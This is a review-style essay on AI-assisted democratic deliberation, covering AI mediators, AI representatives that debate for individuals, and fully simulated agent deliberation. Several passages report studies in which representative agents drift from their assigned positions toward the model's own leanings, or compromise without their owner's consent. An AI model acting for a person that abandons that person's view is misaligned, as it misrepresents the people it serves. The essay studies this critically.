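2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and an election using the predicted rankings decides which drafts to show the group.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account. The members rank these too, and choose between the best original and the best revision.

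The elections use the Schulze method, which compares each pair of drafts by majority vote and settles any cycle by finding the strongest chain of majorities. Near-copies of a draft don't affect the result, though they can under Borda. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election. They add that a designer could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, so whoever picks the rule also decides what counts as fair.

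To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate, gave them some training, and promised them a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better.

The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revision to the original 64% to 68% of the time, though they might have liked anything they had just worked on. In a further test to check for this, some of the later statements came from a machine that had not received the criticisms. Groups ranked these lower than the statements that used the criticisms.

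Participants' own opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. It didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to different views was not enough. However, mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

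Under the deliberation standard, convergence is weak evidence of improvement unless people also become better informed. The machine doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only seeks common ground among people who are already informed. Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual assembly of 200 people, matched to the UK population on five demographic traits, without experts or a fact-finding phase. Opinions shifted substantially after a quarter of an hour on each question. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

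A biased model could have caused the groups' shifts in opinion. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning one way tended to move that way, and found no significant relationship. This makes a crude slant less likely, but the check would not detect a model that wrote the same number of statements for each side but made one side's more persuasive.

### How much a minority counts

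Tessler and colleagues also measured where each group statement stood between the two camps:

statement's position = *w* × minority's average position + (1 − *w*) × majority's average position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight *w* matched that share in the original statements (0.29) and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because people who dislike a draft have more to criticise. The original statements are therefore better under the fidelity standard, but the revised ones are better under the justification standard, because minority members could object and the text changed in response.

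A group statement, like an assembly's recommendations, can win agreement by being vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, in which discussion should not be steered towards consensus. A developer could reduce this vagueness by requiring every draft to specify what the chatbot would do in a few test cases.

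The experiments used groups of five, but a developer might have thousands of comments to summarise. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task, using 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on other qualities. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

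They then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing those who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score. When software picked out opinions with unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

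Fewer than 10% of these people belonged to both minorities. One participant made the rare argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't think it was unusual. A developer therefore can't find every neglected opinion by asking people whether they feel outnumbered. Losing a rare argument reduces opinion fidelity only slightly, but that argument could be the one objection that would have changed the rule.

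The judge model's scores may exaggerate the problem. They correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, and the model may give unusual opinions low scores because its training data contained few of them. The comparison with random groups doesn't rule this out, but asking people with minority views to rate the summaries would.

Another option is to publish a selection of participants' opinions, which preserves their reasons in their own words, instead of writing a summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of making this selection, including a voting rule called justified representation. Suppose 1,000 people take part and the organisers will publish ten opinions. The rule requires that if any 100 people all approve of the same opinion, at least one of them approves of something on the published list.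 This guarantee is weak because the other 99 might approve of nothing on it. A stricter version assigns every participant to one of the ten opinions, in groups as equal as possible. Hafid and colleagues found no method that was best on every measure, but their own rule, which adds a requirement for variety, gave the best balance when the list was short.

### Representatives that argue for one person

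People using an AI mediator still have to write, read and criticise, whereas a person with an AI representative gives one interview and the representative then deliberates for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI representatives so far. After the interviews, the representatives discuss the policy, each sending one message per round, and a separate model redrafts it.

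The researchers first had representatives write rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the representatives already agreed, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some actions. To force real choices, the researchers then had the representatives divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

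They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions. Models also played the people being represented, so the results show which agents get their way but not whether an agent is faithful to a real person. The measure of influence was how closely the final budget matched the one the simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

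Representatives had more influence if they spoke later in a round, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling a representative to argue analytically instead of with personal stories made no significant difference, which should ease critics' concern that deliberation favours people trained in formal argument.

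A repeat of the experiment with five of Google's Gemini models shows how large these effects are. The first two figures below are multiples of the average effect of ten extra words and of one step on a ten-point cooperativeness scale.

| Change to the representative | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | 3.1 points |
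| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 points |

The final budget was 6.2 points closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person had a representative in the group. If the effects are additive, being long-winded and uncooperative is therefore worth about as much as being represented at all. This breaks the principle of equal weight even if the people represented match the population perfectly. People also speak unequally in human groups, but software can enforce a word limit, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. It is harder to stop people from telling their representatives not to compromise.

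### What people thought of their representatives

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three processes in random order.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent that debated for them | 6.9 |
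| Single AI | Gave an interview to a model that wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

On these ratings, representatives closed just over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report 68% for satisfaction, which fits a separate questionnaire, and 82% for fairness. Participants rated representatives and direct discussion about equally fair. But all the other speakers in the direct discussion were AI agents, so the study did not compare representatives with a conversation among people. When participants were asked to imagine choosing between those two, they split evenly.

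Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 points with a representative. Using a representative may preserve nine tenths of the effect of deliberating, or most of the change may have nothing to do with deliberating, since few people will divide 100 points among four priorities exactly the same way twice. People's budgets also changed after the single-AI process, which involved no discussion. A control group would show how much budgets change without any of these processes.

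Compared with direct discussion, people liked having a representative more when it was less cooperative. One participant complained that their agent "was steamrolled". Users would thus have reason to choose an uncompromising representative, since it is both more satisfying and more influential. If everyone did so, nobody would gain an advantage and agreement would be harder to reach.

Experience with a public website suggests people won't supervise their AI representatives closely. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a platform on which agents interview their users, remember the answers and join discussions without asking. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted opinions for them, only eight had revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails inviting them to check.

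Unsupervised agents also wrote similar opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, but the difference suggests that a developer should interview people again for each new question. Longer stored profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive.

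The statements that won on Habermolt were also rather vague. Two AI judges gave them averages of 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges rated them less representative of the agents' opinions, and one judge rated them much less so. A developer that wants a target precise enough to train on may have to accept less agreement.

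### Deliberation without people

Supporters of fully simulated deliberation mostly propose it as a supplement to deliberation among people. Trainee moderators could practise on simulated groups, and officials who need advice within days could preview the arguments. A developer might go further and treat the agents' final votes as the public's view after deliberation.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such votes depend on the discussion. The researchers gave agents the profiles of imaginary Koreans and put them in groups of six, three on each side of a policy question. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the exercise but let each agent see only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models they tested, the groups ended with nearly the same split as in the first run.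 The agents changed position about as much without hearing anyone else's arguments.

The groups' starting positions also mattered little. On six of seven questions, groups ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly divided. On five of the seven, the real public's view lay outside the range of those results. But agents that restated their position in one line before the discussion were much less likely to switch. A developer could therefore make agents more or less likely to switch by changing a sentence in the prompt.

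Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey answers of 498 people who took part in a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

Agents in a simulated debate may change their views because of the model's own leanings rather than other agents' arguments. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents playing Republicans and Democrats debate with a default agent, which was told only that it was American. The partisans drifted towards the default agent's views, and moved the same way when the researchers left it out. Even pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. The researchers then trained a model on 2,000 answers with a particular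 political slant. Agents with the same backstories now drifted towards that slant, which is good evidence that the model caused the drift.

The direction of agents' political drift varies. Republican agents moved towards Democratic positions in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), but in *Physics of Agents* (2026) groups of agents drifted to the right with three of four models. A developer therefore can't correct for the drift by assuming that every model leans left.

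The problem persists in newer models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents firm positions for or against subsidies for electric cars and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. When agents discussed the issue, the two camps stayed apart in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but about four in ten Claude Opus 5 agents ended on the other side. When starting views were more mixed, Claude Opus 5 agents converged almost equally with or without discussion, much as Jang and colleagues found.

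Claude Opus 5 was also the most influential representative in the budget experiment. The tasks were very different, but together the results suggest that a model can be a persuasive advocate and still abandon its assigned position. Before choosing a model to represent people, a developer should test how persuasive it is and whether it keeps to its assigned position.

Simulated deliberation therefore fails the deliberation standard, because nobody's opinion has changed. It does no better on fidelity, since the agents' opinions differed from those in Korean surveys by an average of 29 points even before any discussion. It is more useful under the justification standard, as a way to find arguments. The agents in Jang and colleagues' experiment nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most offered reasons for both sides. Real people could then judge whether those reasons are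 acceptable.

### Whose view is it?

An AI representative starts from a real person's opinions, but it can still produce a view that the person never formed. Suppose Nadia says that a chatbot should never use past conversations without asking. In the discussion, another agent points out that a chatbot that ignores an earlier mention of a nut allergy could recommend a dangerous recipe, and Nadia's representative accepts an exception for health. Nadia might have decided the same, or the model might just tend to compromise, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

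A representative that never changes its position avoids this problem, but the outcome is then a bargain between opinions that people held before deliberating, which the developer could have collected with a survey. To represent what a person would think after deliberating, a representative has to change its position when, and only when, that person would have.

Low and colleagues mention a proposed standard under which AI representatives should reach the same group decision as the people they represent would have. That is too lenient, because errors can cancel out. If one representative wrongly gives way and another wrongly holds firm, the group decision can still be correct even though both people were misrepresented. A stricter test would have representatives discuss a question just before their owners attend a real deliberative event on it, using the same briefing. Researchers would then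 compare each representative's final view with its owner's. To be useful, a representative would have to match its owner's final view more closely than one that kept the owner's initial view.

Even an accurate prediction would not change Nadia herself. In *Position*, Enríquez and colleagues argue that some benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and mutual justification, require people to take part. If Nadia never hears about the allergy, she has no more reason than before to accept the exception, and the people who disagree with her have justified their views only to software.

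The obvious remedy is for the representative to bring a changed position back to the person it represents, as a lawyer brings a settlement back to a client. It could explain the allergy argument to Nadia and ask whether she accepts the exception. If she does, the view is hers, and she has deliberated for a few minutes. Experience with Habermolt suggests that this step should be required. A developer could count a changed position only after the person has read the strongest argument on each side and confirmed the change. This would take far less time than a weekend event, though it would teach people less.

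A good reply to some of these objections, from Anthis and colleagues, is that the realistic alternative is often no public input at all. An AI representative could take part in discussions that are too technical for a public panel, or that use information a company or government can't share. It could also join many more discussions than a person has time for.

The reply is more convincing for technical questions. Suppose a company must decide how many harmless requests a chatbot may refuse to block one dangerous request. Most people can't judge the test results, but they can say how much inconvenience they would accept for a given reduction in risk. A representative could apply that preference to the technical options and then explain its choice in plain language. This would work only if the interview had recorded the person's reasons.

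Confidential questions are harder, because the person can't check the result. If the company has found a flaw in its safeguards that attackers could use, a representative could discuss it on the company's computers and send out only a vote. Nadia would then have to trust a model she didn't choose to respond to a briefing she can't read, and nobody could show her the reasons for the decision. The experiments don't show how well this would work, because none of their topics required specialist training or secret information. An independent auditor could check the briefing and the discussion at the time. Once the company had fixed the flaw, it could publish both so people could see what their representatives had agreed to.
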